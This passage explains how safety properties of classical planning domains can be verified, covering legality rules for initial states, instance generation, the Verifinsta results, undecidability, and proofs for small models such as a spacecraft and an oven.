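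Even for ordinary domains, the domain file allows problems that its designer never intended. In Blocksworld, a standard domain about stacking blocks, a problem can start with a block on top of itself. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, add rules that define which initial states are legal. One rule derives which blocks are above which others, and another makes a state illegal if any block is above itself. For a fixed domain, a program can test a problem against such rules in polynomial time.

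They also give the whole domain one goal. Individual problems can still have different requirements, which are listed in the initial state. A cave problem could start with facts such as *photo-wanted(L1)*, and the common goal would be to have every wanted photo and every diver out of the water. This would rule out the photo-only goal that Shrinah and Eder called illegal.

Moving the goals into the initial state would also let a model checker that accepts several initial states cover all 1,023 goals in one run. The exponential growth would remain, since the model could have up to 1,023 times as many states. A tool such as NuSMV, which can represent large sets of states by a formula instead of listing them, may be able to reuse much of the computation across goals. Grundke and colleagues mention model checking as a possible use of their formalism, including checking whether a domain can have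 states with certain properties, but they don't carry it out.

Engineers could also use the rules to generate problems to check. In *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025) generate legal problems by translating the rules into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy given rules. They wanted training examples for planners that learn, but each generated problem also supplies an initial state and a goal for a goal-constrained check. Since a domain typically has infinitely many legal problems, these checks would cover only a sample of them.

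The rules can be wrong, just like the actions. In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) tested 1,688 problems from nine competition domains against rules of this kind, with limits of 5 minutes and 4 gibibytes of memory per problem. Their tool found 1,560 problems legal and 13 illegal, and reached no verdict on 115. Raising the time limit to 30 minutes settled only 8 more.

One illegal problem marked a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. But in a domain about making sandwiches for children, the tool at first rejected 127 of 188 problems, mostly because the rules required as many portions of bread as sandwiches, whereas the competition's problem generator provided as many as there were children. Verifying the domain's safety with these rules would not have covered most of the problems that planners had to solve.

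Even with correct rules, no algorithm can decide for every domain whether some legal problem has an unsafe plan. A domain's actions can imitate the steps of a computer program, with objects as memory cells and rules that require the memory to be blank at the start. If halting is both the goal and a violation of the safety property, then some legal problem has an unsafe plan exactly when the program halts, given enough memory. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. An engineer can avoid this by limiting the number of objects, for example to two divers and ten locations, which leaves finitely many problems to check.

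For some domains, a short proof covers every problem. In the repaired spacecraft model, no action can turn on one device while the other is running, so if the legality rules also forbid starting with both on, no plan for any legal problem can violate the requirement. The proof requires checking five actions instead of thousands of states. It works by establishing G(p), so for a model where G(p) fails, such as the first oven, the proof would instead have to show that no sequence of actions leads from an error to the goal.

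Shrinah's later paper, *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021), presents a tool that tests whether two domain models can solve the same problems for any set of objects. The tool does not check safety, but an engineer might use its result to transfer a safety verdict from one model to the other. This works for G(p) if both models reach the same states from each initial state. It can still fail for the goal-constrained check, because one oven model may pass through the error before reaching Heat while the other reaches the error only after Heat.
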